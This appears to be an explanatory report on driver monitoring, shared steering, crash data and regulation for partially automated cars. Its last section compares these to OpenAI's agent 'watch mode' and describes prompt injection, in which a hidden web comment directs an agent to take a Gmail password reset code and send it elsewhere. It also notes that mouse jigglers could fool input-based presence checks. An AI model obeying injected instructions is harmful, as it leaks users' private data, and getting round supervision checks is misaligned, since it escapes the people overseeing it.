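Driver monitors respond only after attention has lapsed, and geofences don't keep drivers attentive. Carmakers can also try to keep drivers involved from the start by leaving them part of the steering. How drivers share the steering depends on what they believe the car can do, and regulators have argued that Tesla's product names encouraged the wrong beliefs.

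### How a driver and a car steer together

Cooperative steering lets the driver steer within the lane without switching the automation off. For example, a driver passing a large truck can turn the wheel slightly to move toward the far side of the lane, and the system keeps assisting.

Another JTEKT paper, *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems) by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, describes the usual way to combine the driver's steering with lane centering. The steering motor adds two torques. One amplifies the driver's effort, as in ordinary power steering, and the other pushes the car toward the center of the lane. A weight sets how strong the centering is.

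In a simplified model, the centering torque is K × e, where K is this weight and e is the car's distance from the lane center. A driver who applies a steady torque T can hold the car at a distance T/K from the center, and a crosswind equivalent to a torque D pushes it off center by D/K. Halving K therefore halves the torque the driver needs to hold the car at a given distance from the center, but doubles how far the wind moves it.

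Carmakers often manage this conflict with an override threshold, a level of driver torque above which the software weakens the lane centering. A higher threshold means the driver has to push harder on the wheel to override the centering, but with a low threshold, small unintended hand movements can weaken it too.

*The Rules of Engagement* (Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, 2024) discusses shared steering as a way to discourage misuse. Citing this work, the NTSB explains that a lower threshold makes sharing easier but lets the car wander more within its lane, which the driver can notice and which discourages overreliance. This fits the flight-simulator experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied than when it stayed constant. So far, the benefit of imperfect centering in cars is supported mostly by engineering arguments, and a car that wanders too much could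 lead drivers to switch the system off.

The NTSB also notes that the benefit applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allows cooperative steering, but neither driver in the two fatal Ford crashes was using it as intended. The cabin camera showed that the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it.

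### Centering only for drivers who steer

The JTEKT engineers wanted to avoid the trade-off between centering the car precisely and letting the driver share the steering easily. Their alternative, admittance control, combines steering angles instead of torques. The software estimates how far the driver's torque would turn the wheel, adds that to the automation's target angle, and steers precisely to the total. The car can then follow its lane closely when the driver isn't steering and still respond to a light touch on the wheel.

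Fuchs and colleagues consider such precise steering suitable for hands-free driving but not, by itself, for partial automation, because it could make drivers trust the car too much. They built a version that stops centering when the car is already near the middle of the lane and the driver applies no force. The centering help returns when the driver steers. If the driver lets go for long enough, the car will drift, with only an ordinary lane-keeping system to stop it from leaving its lane.

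The same idea has been applied to lane changes. The driver signals, then turns the wheel against some resistance. Once the car is more than 0.2 meters off its planned path, the system guides it into the next lane. Many existing systems make the whole lane change themselves after the driver signals with a hand on the wheel, but those actions don't show that the driver has checked for traffic.

Six experienced drivers tried these functions at 50 km/h on a straight one-kilometer road. The engineers measured the driver's power, P = T × ω, where T is the driver's torque and ω is how fast the steering wheel turns. In the lane-centering test, drivers put in less power with the new system than in manual driving, but more than with conventional centering, where they did almost nothing. The precision of their lane position was also between that of manual driving and conventional centering.

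This shows that the design leaves drivers with some physical work, but not that it keeps them attentive. Participants had to keep their hands on the wheel, so the test could not show whether they would otherwise have let go, and it included nothing to distract them. The evidence falls well short of supporting Fuchs and colleagues' suggestion that such designs could make driver monitoring unnecessary. People text even when they do all of the steering themselves. If a driver falls asleep, this design withdraws the centering when the driver most needs it.

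The Volvo test-track experiment also leaves the question open. Drivers still crashed with their hands on the wheel, but they only had to hold it, and having to steer might have made them readier to act.

### Systems that switch off when the driver steers

Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allowed cooperative steering when the IIHS studied it in 2023 and 2024, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise did not. After steering, an Autopilot driver had to reactivate the lane centering. Super Cruise could resume by itself, sometimes with a delay, but only once the driver had returned the car to the center of the lane and stopped steering, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024).

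NHTSA found that Autopilot also resisted the driver's steering before it switched off. The agency thought this could discourage drivers from getting involved, because a small correction meant overcoming the resistance and then losing the automated steering.

The argument for switching off is that it makes clear who is steering. If the system stays on, a driver who thinks it is off may be surprised when it moves the wheel. But switching off prevents confusion only if drivers know that it happens, and most apparently don't. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) showed owners of all four makes a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other. Most owners of each make, including Tesla and GM, believed their own system would stay on. A driver who believes this could easily miss an accidental override, like those NHTSA suspected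 in some Autopilot crashes.

### What 1,260 owners said they would do

Mueller and colleagues also asked whether cooperative steering makes drivers more willing to act. They surveyed 316 Tesla, 316 GM, 314 Ford and 314 Nissan or Infiniti owners online, all of whom regularly used partial automation. To screen out people unfamiliar with it, they asked respondents to find information on a picture of their car's display.

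The owners watched highway videos filmed from a car of their own make with the automation on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line. In the third, the truck and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. The table gives the percentage of owners who said they would steer to one side of their lane, and the percentage who said they would have no hands on the wheel.

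| System | Steer aside, clear road | Steer aside, swerving trailer | No hands, clear road | No hands, swerving trailer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot (not cooperative) | 11 | 33 | 7 | 9 |
| Super Cruise (not cooperative) | 16 | 33 | 9 | 11 |
| BlueCruise (cooperative) | 22 | 44 | 11 | 7 |
| ProPILOT Assist (cooperative) | 22 | 41 | 4 | 3 |

After adjusting for what owners said they would do without automation, the researchers found that owners of cooperative systems were 36 percent more likely to say they would steer aside on the clear road (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 77 percent). The figures were 26 percent beside the steady trailer (8 to 45 percent) and 29 percent beside the swerving one (12 to 46 percent).

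The researchers adjusted the results of the question about hands for how often owners usually drove hands-free. Owners of cooperative systems were 40 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady trailer (9 to 61 percent) and 48 percent less likely beside the swerving one (22 to 67 percent). There was no clear difference on the open road.

These relative differences are small in absolute terms. Beside the swerving trailer, about 10 percent of owners of noncooperative systems said they would have no hands on the wheel, compared with about 5 percent of owners of cooperative systems. Roughly three-quarters of both groups said they would use both hands.

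It is also unclear whether the steering design caused the difference. Most owners did not know how their system responded to steering, so any effect would have to come from habit. Mueller suggested that having to reactivate a system repeatedly may discourage drivers from intervening. But different people buy different cars, and even when imagining a clear road without automation, 27 percent of Ford owners and 29 percent of Nissan owners said they would steer to one side, compared with 16 percent of Tesla owners and 19 percent of GM owners. The adjustment accounts for that habit but not for every other difference between the groups. The owners were also watching a video and describing what they would do, which may not match what they do on the road.

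Many drivers may not want to share the steering. Depending on the make, only 13 to 18 percent of owners said they preferred to be involved in it, while 66 to 76 percent preferred to let the system handle it. Long, straight highways also require very little steering from either the driver or the system.

### Better steering, more distraction?

If imperfect steering keeps drivers involved, smoother steering might make them less involved. The NTSB links longer uninterrupted steering to more distraction, citing *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025). That paper is the published report of the four-week Volvo trial, in which three groups of drivers used successive versions of the software.

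Before the first update, the automatic steering had cut out in places such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane markings. Each interruption would have briefly returned the steering to the driver, so removing them could plausibly have made it easier for drivers to start doing something else. In the last group, distracting activities lasted an average of 19 seconds with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with about 10 seconds in manual driving.

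But Volvo told the researchers that the updates also let drivers steer more before the centering became inactive. The later cars were therefore more cooperative as well as more continuous, and their drivers were still the most distracted. With Pilot Assist on, these drivers spent about a quarter of their time using a phone or the car's controls. In the second half of the month, their hands-off periods averaged only 3.8 seconds, compared with 11.1 seconds in the first group. That may reflect the new steering, the stronger warnings or both, but shorter hands-off periods did not mean drivers were paying attention to the road.

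The NTSB's summary is firmer than the researchers' conclusion. Reagan said in the IIHS press release that the team "couldn't say for sure" that the software changes explained the differences among the groups.

### Who treats the car as self-driving

In another IIHS survey, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent across makers. CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* identifies the systems as Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist. According to the NTSB, owners who were more comfortable doing so also reported doing more things unrelated to driving. Owners of all three makes thought such activities were safer with the automation on.

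Product names may be one reason for the gap between makers. NHTSA argued that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, while other makers generally use words such as "assist," "sense" or "team" that imply working together. The system with "Assist" in its name had the lowest share of owners who were comfortable treating it as self-driving. But Super Cruise, not Autopilot, had the highest share. It allows hands-free driving on some roads, which may influence drivers more than its name does.

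The later survey of 1,260 owners also casts doubt on the idea that names explain most of the difference. Thirty-eight percent of Nissan and Infiniti owners thought ProPILOT Assist allowed them to drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, not far below the 45 percent of Tesla owners who thought the same of Autopilot. Both systems required hands on the wheel. A third of the Nissan and Infiniti owners said they drove hands-free most or all of the time, slightly more than in the Tesla group, but another 33 percent said they never did, compared with 19 percent of Tesla owners.

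Owners do not reliably learn what their cars can do from advertising, either. Despite heavy advertising of hands-free driving, 59 percent of GM owners and 46 percent of Ford owners thought their systems were not designed for extended hands-free use.

To isolate the effect of a name, researchers would have to give the same system different names and compare what people believe and do. Surveys of owners can't do this because each name comes with a different car, advertising campaign and group of buyers. A name probably matters most before people have much experience with a system. The NTSB points out that drivers revise their expectations as they use the automation, and that unfamiliarity was not a factor in any of the partial-automation crashes it has investigated. After months of uneventful driving, a driver may trust the car too much whatever the system is called.

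### California's case against Tesla's marketing

California's case against Tesla concerned misleading advertising, so it did not have to settle how much names affect driving. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of advertising its cars, beginning in May 2021, as if they could drive themselves. After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge agreed that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading and violated state law. The ruling said that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers," as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

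In December 2025, the California DMV adopted the judge's findings, which also covered the term "Full Self-Driving Capability" (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect.

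Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in California, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed its use of "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. Researchers could compare new owners' beliefs before and after the change to help show whether names matter. But earlier buyers have already seen the old marketing, and Tesla's software keeps changing.

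Tesla customers in California have had less success with a separate lawsuit over the company's self-driving claims. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed them to sue as a class, as reported in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether Tesla had misled them. The customers then asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for class actions over deceptive advertising, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

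## Tests, crash data and legal requirements

Carmakers combine monitoring, warnings, operating limits and shared steering in different ways, so buyers and regulators need a way to compare whole systems. Testing organizations can test the safeguards on a track, but it is much harder to find out whether the safeguards prevent crashes, because US crash data usually doesn't show whether the automation was on.

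### How the IIHS tests safeguards

To test driver monitoring, IIHS engineers cover the camera with black foil, or drape cheesecloth over the driver's baseball cap to hide the face without blocking the driver's view. The driver then tries at least three times to switch the automation on. In another version, the engineers cover the camera or the face while the automation is running and wait 10 seconds for an alert. If a car monitors the driver through the steering wheel, they also attach an ankle weight to the wheel to see whether the system registers it as a hand.

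In the eye-tracking test, the driver faces forward with both hands on the wheel but looks down at its center for up to 15 seconds. The engineers run nearly every test three times. Between most runs, the driver gets out, locks the car and starts again, presumably so that warnings from one run don't affect the next.

The tests take place in daylight and good weather, and the driver doesn't wear sunglasses when the camera has to track the eyes. The results therefore show how a monitor performs in fairly easy conditions, whereas both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened at night.

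A good rating also depends on features other than monitoring. The automation must not start if the driver is unbelted or has turned off automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention. The driver must start or confirm every lane change. After a stop in traffic, cruise control must not resume by itself if the driver is looking away or the stop has lasted more than two minutes.

### The first ratings

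IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None met all the requirements for driver monitoring. The table shows seven of the systems and four of the seven categories.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
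| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |
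| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal | Poor |

The systems differed widely. When the test driver looked away while holding the foam block, Teammate gave a visual and audible alert after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems gave no such combined alert within 15 seconds. Three took no emergency action, however long the driver ignored the warnings. The two Tesla systems ran software from before the December 2023 recall, so their ratings don't reflect its changes.

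David Harkey, the institute's president, pointed out that at least one system did well in each category, so the industry already had the solutions. The IIHS expected rapid improvement, but in January 2026 its list of ratings still contained only these 14 systems, so it is hard to tell how much carmakers have improved since.

### What the ratings missed in BlueCruise

According to the NTSB, both the IIHS and Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other carmakers' systems. The IIHS in fact rated it poor overall, but gave Ford's two systems the highest driver monitoring ratings of the 14 it rated. It published the ratings on March 12, 2024, nine days after the Philadelphia crash, and they covered the model of car involved in the crash.

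The IIHS had found one of the weaknesses that mattered in the Philadelphia crash, which was that BlueCruise did not detect when the test driver's hands were holding a phone-sized block. But its eye-tracking test could not reveal the problem in the San Antonio crash. Brief glances at the road reset Ford's timer, and the test driver looks down continuously.

Euro NCAP tests for repeated short glances away from the road. It also gives carmakers a stronger reason to improve than IIHS does, because a car needs a monitor that tracks the driver's eyes or head to get Euro NCAP's top safety rating. The criteria that IIHS (2026) lists for its Top Safety Pick awards cover crash tests, headlights and crash prevention, but not the safeguards for partial automation, so a car with a poor safeguard rating can still win.

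Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organization, began rating partial automation in 2023. According to the IIHS, it had announced that it would award points for these systems only if they monitored drivers adequately. Consumer Reports and the IIHS have reached different conclusions about some of the same vehicles. The NTSB sees this as a sign that the industry needs authoritative agreement on what makes a system safe.

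Neither of them tests how well adaptive cruise control works, and NHTSA's safety ratings don't either. This is a serious gap, because a buyer could not have learned about the Ford's 65 mph cutoff for stationary vehicles from any of these American ratings. Euro NCAP added such tests in 2024, including ones in which the car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to about 81 mph.

### Why crash counts can't rank systems

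Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was in use at impact or in the 30 seconds before it. A crash qualifies if it kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, involves a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, sets off an airbag, or requires a vehicle to be towed.

By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total. The next two carmakers had reported 99 and 60, and none of the others more than 31. Carmakers can report only the crashes they know about. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, and 83 percent of its reports came from that data. The counts alone therefore don't show that Tesla's systems are far more dangerous than other carmakers'.

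The NTSB found that Ford's data programs weren't built to find crashes like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia and did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators asked about it. The car in the Philadelphia crash had automatically called 911, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

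Automatic reporting may not explain the whole gap. Without the 83 percent, Tesla would still have about 415 reports, nearly as many as the roughly 430 from all other carmakers combined. But we can't conclude from this that Tesla's systems are more dangerous, because the reports don't include how many miles people drive with each system on. A system with ten times as many crashes as another has half the crash rate if people drive twenty times as many miles with it.

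In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers report those miles. NHTSA didn't, and in 2026 the NTSB closed that recommendation and issued new ones. Under one of them, NHTSA would require new cars with partial automation to automatically notify their manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer must report. This would make the crash count more complete, but none of the new recommendations covers miles, so the public still couldn't calculate a crash rate for each system even if NHTSA adopted them all.

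### What the cars record

Investigators also struggle to find out what happened in a single crash. The computer that ran BlueCruise saved only the last 2 seconds before the Philadelphia crash and nothing from the San Antonio crash. A separate stream of data to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on, and Ford needed a special tool from the driver monitor's supplier.

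The NTSB wants new cars with partial automation to record at least:

- whether the system was available
- when the driver engaged it, and when the car refused to activate it
- the alerts the driver received
- faults in the automation, automatic emergency braking, collision warning, driver monitoring, lane centering and lane departure prevention

This minimum list leaves out the direction of the driver's gaze. In San Antonio, the driver's last glances at the screen triggered no alert and the monitor had no fault, so a record of only the listed items would have shown nothing wrong in the final seconds. Investigators discovered the problem because the Ford also saved gaze direction. NHTSA could add gaze to the list, since the recommendation lets the agency include other systems.

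US rules for event data recorders, the devices that save information around a crash, don't cover partial automation. In 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the rate from 2 to 10 readings a second, but added nothing about automation. In 2025, it dropped a plan to consider doing so. In the European Union, recorders in all new passenger cars since July 2024 must record the state of safety and accident-avoidance systems. According to the NTSB, this effectively captures partial automation too.

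### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Partial automation could make driving safer. Adaptive cruise control tends to keep a longer distance from the car ahead, and lane centering could keep a car from drifting. But most cars with these features also have automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention, which act only in an emergency. To make these cars safer, partial automation has to prevent crashes that the emergency features would not.

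*Convenience or safety system* (2024), by Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is the most careful test. She used police reports from 17 states to study Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. She estimated crashes per mile from odometer readings, and counted only rear-end crashes and those involving unintended lane departures, the types that partial automation might prevent.

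Like other researchers, she knew which cars had the automation but not whether it was on, so she compared crashes on different types of road. Drivers use these systems mostly on highways, so any benefit should be large there and small on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. If the cars with automation crash less on both types of road, something else probably explains the difference.

The Nissan results looked promising at first. IIHS (2024) reported that Rogues with automatic emergency braking had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues without crash avoidance features. The reduction was 54 percent with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62 percent with the full ProPILOT Assist system. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist therefore had about 17 percent fewer rear-end crashes than those with only emergency braking and adaptive cruise control (0.38 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.83).

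But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have used the system. Better headlights may explain part of the benefit. Many Rogues had headlights that the IIHS rated poor, while those with ProPILOT Assist more often had better ones. The difference in crash rates was also greatest in the dark. For the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane departures. She left out their rear-end crashes because the cars with partial automation also had better emergency braking.

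The Highway Loss Data Institute, which is affiliated with the IIHS, found a similar pattern in insurance data. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8 percent lower for Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking, and adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist did not lower them further. These claims include many low-speed collisions, though, which could hide a benefit on highways.

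A much larger study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. It comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers pool their data. Cars with lane keeping assistance, which steers only when the car is about to leave its lane, had 5.3 percent fewer single-vehicle road departures. Cars that also had lane centering had 4.4 percent fewer. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2 and 10.6 percent, respectively.

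Lane centering therefore made little measurable difference. By comparison, automatic emergency braking cut the crashes it targets by 49 percent. Tesla does not participate in PARTS, so the results do not cover its cars.

These studies could still miss a real benefit. Suppose a fifth of the relevant crashes would otherwise happen with partial automation on, and it prevents a quarter of those. Cars that have it would then show only a 5 percent reduction (0.25 × 0.2), which differences in headlights or drivers could easily hide. The studies could miss a harmful effect for the same reason. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), published in August, still could not determine whether any system was on at the time of a crash.

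Newer systems may also do better than a 2017 BMW's, but Cicchino cites a study of GM cars by Leslie and colleagues that found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise. Super Cruise is closer to what regulators now ask for, because it monitors the driver with a camera and works only on certain roads.

### Does driver monitoring prevent crashes?

No study seems to have isolated the effect of driver monitoring on crashes, so the evidence in its favor is indirect. Warnings change what drivers do with their hands and eyes, and research on distraction links long looks away from the road to crashes. It is reasonable to expect a monitor that shortens those looks to prevent some crashes.

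The benefit of driver monitoring could be much larger or smaller than studies of manual driving suggest. With partial automation, looking away from the road is dangerous mainly when the automation also fails. Each second of looking away is therefore less risky on average, but the failures may come exactly when the driver needs to act quickly. Monitoring could also change how people drive in ways that glance studies don't capture. For example, drivers might trust the car more because they expect it to warn them.

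Directly testing whether a better monitor reduces crashes would take a great deal of data, because crashes are rare. Ford reported 35 in four and a half years. If a better monitor reduced crashes by 10 percent, researchers would need about 1,500 crashes among cars with the old monitor, and equal mileage with the new one, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction with a standard statistical test.

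Tesla changes its driver monitoring through software updates, and its cars have been in enough crashes that researchers could, in principle, compare crash rates before and after an update. They would need the update dates, the miles driven with the automation on and a way to account for other changes in the same software. Tesla holds much of this information. Until it or another carmaker releases such data, the case for monitoring depends on evidence about where drivers look and on crashes in which a better monitor might have helped.

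### The rules in force

The European Union has the broadest requirement. Since July 7, 2026, every new passenger car sold there has needed a distraction warning system that tracks the driver's gaze. The rule had applied to newly launched models since 2024. Shu (2026) notes in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that the rule has made such monitoring standard in one of the world's largest car markets.

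According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the system must warn drivers who look away for more than three to six seconds, depending on the car's speed. The warning must include a visual signal and either a sound or something they can feel. It works in both manual and automated driving. Carmakers can let drivers turn off the monitoring or the warnings, but both must come back on when the car restarts.

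This rule sets a minimum, requiring a warning but not a slowdown or a lockout. Its limit on the length of a single look away would not have triggered a warning for the San Antonio driver's last short glances at the screen. The off switch also makes more sense for someone driving manually, who may find the warnings annoying but has to keep steering, than for someone whose car will keep driving if they stop paying attention.

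UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, deals directly with partial automation. In countries that apply the regulation, carmakers need approval for a system before they can sell it. The system has to check that the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if the driver is not. In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance," its term for partial automation. The draft would require these systems to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze.

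The United States does not apply the UN regulation and has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The four versions of its Department of Transportation's automated vehicle policy cover only Levels 3 to 5. NHTSA can act against a defective system once it is on the road, as it did with the Autopilot recall. But investigators must first collect evidence of harm, which is slow when the crash data are so incomplete.

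NHTSA is still doing research, and in June 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed study of a prototype that would combine gaze with heart rate, the car's position in its lane and the time to a possible collision. Congress told the agency to write a rule by 2024 requiring new cars to detect impaired drivers and to prevent or limit their driving. NHTSA missed that deadline and now aims to finish by 2027, Reason reports. Such a rule would matter in cases like the Philadelphia crash but would not ensure that a sober driver watches the road.

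A US standard would also have to specify how well a monitor must work. The Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia both had a camera, so a rule requiring only a camera would have made no difference in either case.

### Privacy in the cabin

Some people worry about a camera pointing at the driver's face for the whole trip, and the EU rule makes it hard to buy a new car without one. Reason magazine describes the systems as spying on drivers. It also reports concerns that they will raise car prices and distract drivers with warnings whenever they change the radio station or glance at a passenger.

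The main reply is that a car can analyze images without keeping them. Under the EU rule, the system must be a "closed loop" that continuously records and retains only the data it needs to work. A few seconds of gaze readings are enough to measure how long the driver has been looking away. The monitor doesn't need to store video or identify the driver. Reason objects that it is unclear how anyone will enforce this limit. The objection has some merit, since an owner can't easily check what the software keeps, and carmakers can change the software after the sale.

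According to the NTSB, Ford sent driving data from its cars only if the owner agreed. But the owner's consent offers limited protection, because the camera faces whoever is driving, who may be a relative or someone borrowing the car.

Strict limits on storage also have a safety drawback, because if cars keep only the monitor's conclusions, investigators may never learn that those conclusions were wrong. For the San Antonio crash, investigators could reconstruct the driver's glances without video, using the monitor's simple labels, such as "windshield." In Philadelphia, however, the labels were misleading, and only the still image showed the object in the driver's hand.

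One compromise would be to save a few images only when a crash occurs, keep them in the car, and require the owner's permission or a court order to view them. The car would then store no images from most trips, but investigators could still compare the monitor's output with what the driver was actually doing.

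## AI agents that pause when the user looks away

OpenAI has tried something close to driver monitoring on computers. In January 2025, it released Operator, an agent that used websites on people's behalf, for example to order groceries or make reservations. On certain sites, Operator worked only while the user seemed to be watching, a feature OpenAI called watch mode. The company kept watch mode in two later products, but its current cloud-based browser agent continues working after the user leaves.

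### How watch mode worked

Operator viewed web pages as screenshots and used them with a virtual mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the product's risks and safeguards, explains that watch mode required the user to supervise the agent on sites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email services. If the user became inactive or left the page, the system paused the agent and displayed a warning that the site handled sensitive data. The agent stayed paused until the user came back to monitor it.

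OpenAI wanted supervision partly because the agent made mistakes and partly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for the product that replaced Operator in July 2025, gives an example. While looking for a restaurant, the agent comes across a malicious comment telling it to find a password reset code in the user's Gmail and send it to another website. A user who was watching could stop the agent when it opened the wrong email.

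According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), once ChatGPT agent had entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. Otherwise, an agent that had read someone's email could take that information to an ordinary website while the user wasn't watching. In OpenAI's tests, the model on its own resisted only 78 percent of attacks that tried to extract information already in the conversation.

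Watch mode was stricter than any of the escalations used in cars, since an agent can usually stop right away without doing harm. But it depended on OpenAI correctly judging which sites were sensitive, much as a geofence depends on its map.

### What a computer can tell about its user

In its description of watch mode, OpenAI doesn't specify how the system detected inactivity or how long it waited. A web page can normally find out from the browser whether its tab is visible and whether its window has focus, meaning that anything the user types goes there. It can also record when the user last typed, scrolled or moved the mouse, and count the user as inactive after a set time without input.

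Neither signal measures where the user is looking. A tab stays visible and in focus while the user reads a phone or makes coffee. A window can also lose focus while the user is still watching it, as when someone with two monitors types in one window and watches the agent in another.

An input timer would eventually detect that the user had left, but a short timer would also keep interrupting people who are paying attention, because watching an agent doesn't require touching the mouse. Torque sensors cause a similar problem when they trigger repeated warnings for drivers with a light grip. Input is also easy to fake. People can already buy "mouse jigglers," which move the cursor so that a computer doesn't go idle, and these would probably defeat an input timer as easily as the Autopilot Buddy defeated Tesla's torque sensor.

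Like steering-wheel torque, page focus and input are evidence that somebody is there, but not that the person is reading the page or understands what the agent is doing. A webcam could also show where the user is looking, but that still wouldn't show understanding, as with the Volvo drivers who looked straight at the object they hit.

The user's presence still has some value, because a user has to be there to stop the agent. But Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, went further in a statement reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, writing that pausing when the user leaves the tab "ensures you stay aware - and in control" of the agent's actions. The signals can't support his claim about awareness.

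Research on vigilance also gives reason for doubt. ChatGPT agent usually took 5 to 30 minutes to finish a task, which is often long enough for the vigilance decrement to set in. A user who watches an agent sort email for half an hour, with nothing going wrong, is doing a task rather like the Clock Test.

### Why the watching stopped

Stuckey was writing about Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that OpenAI released in October 2025. Atlas had watch mode too. Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us* describes a reporter asking the agent to collect contact details from a week of work email. A warning appeared over the mailbox: "Sensitive: ChatGPT will only work while you view the tab." The reporter wrote that this "kind of ruined the point," which was to do other things while the agent worked.

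Supervision is less of a burden for drivers, who have to sit in the car anyway. People often give a task to an agent so that they don't have to be there, and watch mode takes away much of that benefit. Users also had reason to feel that OpenAI was leaving the difficult work of catching attacks to them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, thought the main defense against prompt injection in Atlas seemed to be expecting users to watch carefully at all times.

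Stuckey also recommended a "logged out mode," in which the agent had no access to the user's accounts. This limits the damage without requiring the user's attention, but it rules out tasks such as sorting email. mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) praises the mode but asks whether people will use it "when logged in mode is right there."

OpenAI then moved toward longer tasks. In February 2026, it made the Atlas agent more persistent at tedious work such as going through hundreds of emails, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas release notes*. In July, it introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). OpenAI planned to retire Atlas on August 9, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). ChatGPT agent is no longer available either.

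ChatGPT Work's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, so it can continue when the user's own machine is off. At first, it worked only on public pages and stopped if a site required the user to sign in, according to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that OpenAI began letting people sign in to sites through the browser in late August.

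The cloud browser can now work in a signed-in account with nobody watching, which watch mode was meant to prevent. OpenAI suggests using it to reconcile invoices and update accounting records. The browser pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, but not when the user leaves. The user must be present to sign in, and a second model checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing. But the account then stays signed in until the session expires, so later tasks can start there without another sign-in.

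OpenAI does not seem to have explained why it stopped requiring users to watch here. When it launched ChatGPT agent, it said only that it might revisit watch mode as it improved other safeguards and learned from experience. Inconvenience may have been the reason, but there is little evidence for that. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* describes a fall from four million weekly paying users to under one million within months. It attributes the fall to people not knowing about the product or what to use it for, and to problems with speed, reliability and security, but doesn't mention supervision.

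Better models are another possible reason. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI (2025) found that Operator's original model was susceptible to 23 percent of prompt injections in its tests, and a newer model to 20 percent. By the time the cloud browser could sign in to websites, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted about 96 percent of injected instructions in a different OpenAI test. That is a good reason to rely less on a distracted human, but attackers can try more than once. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts had an estimated 27 percent chance of success against Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5 percent for Astra, which followed in September.

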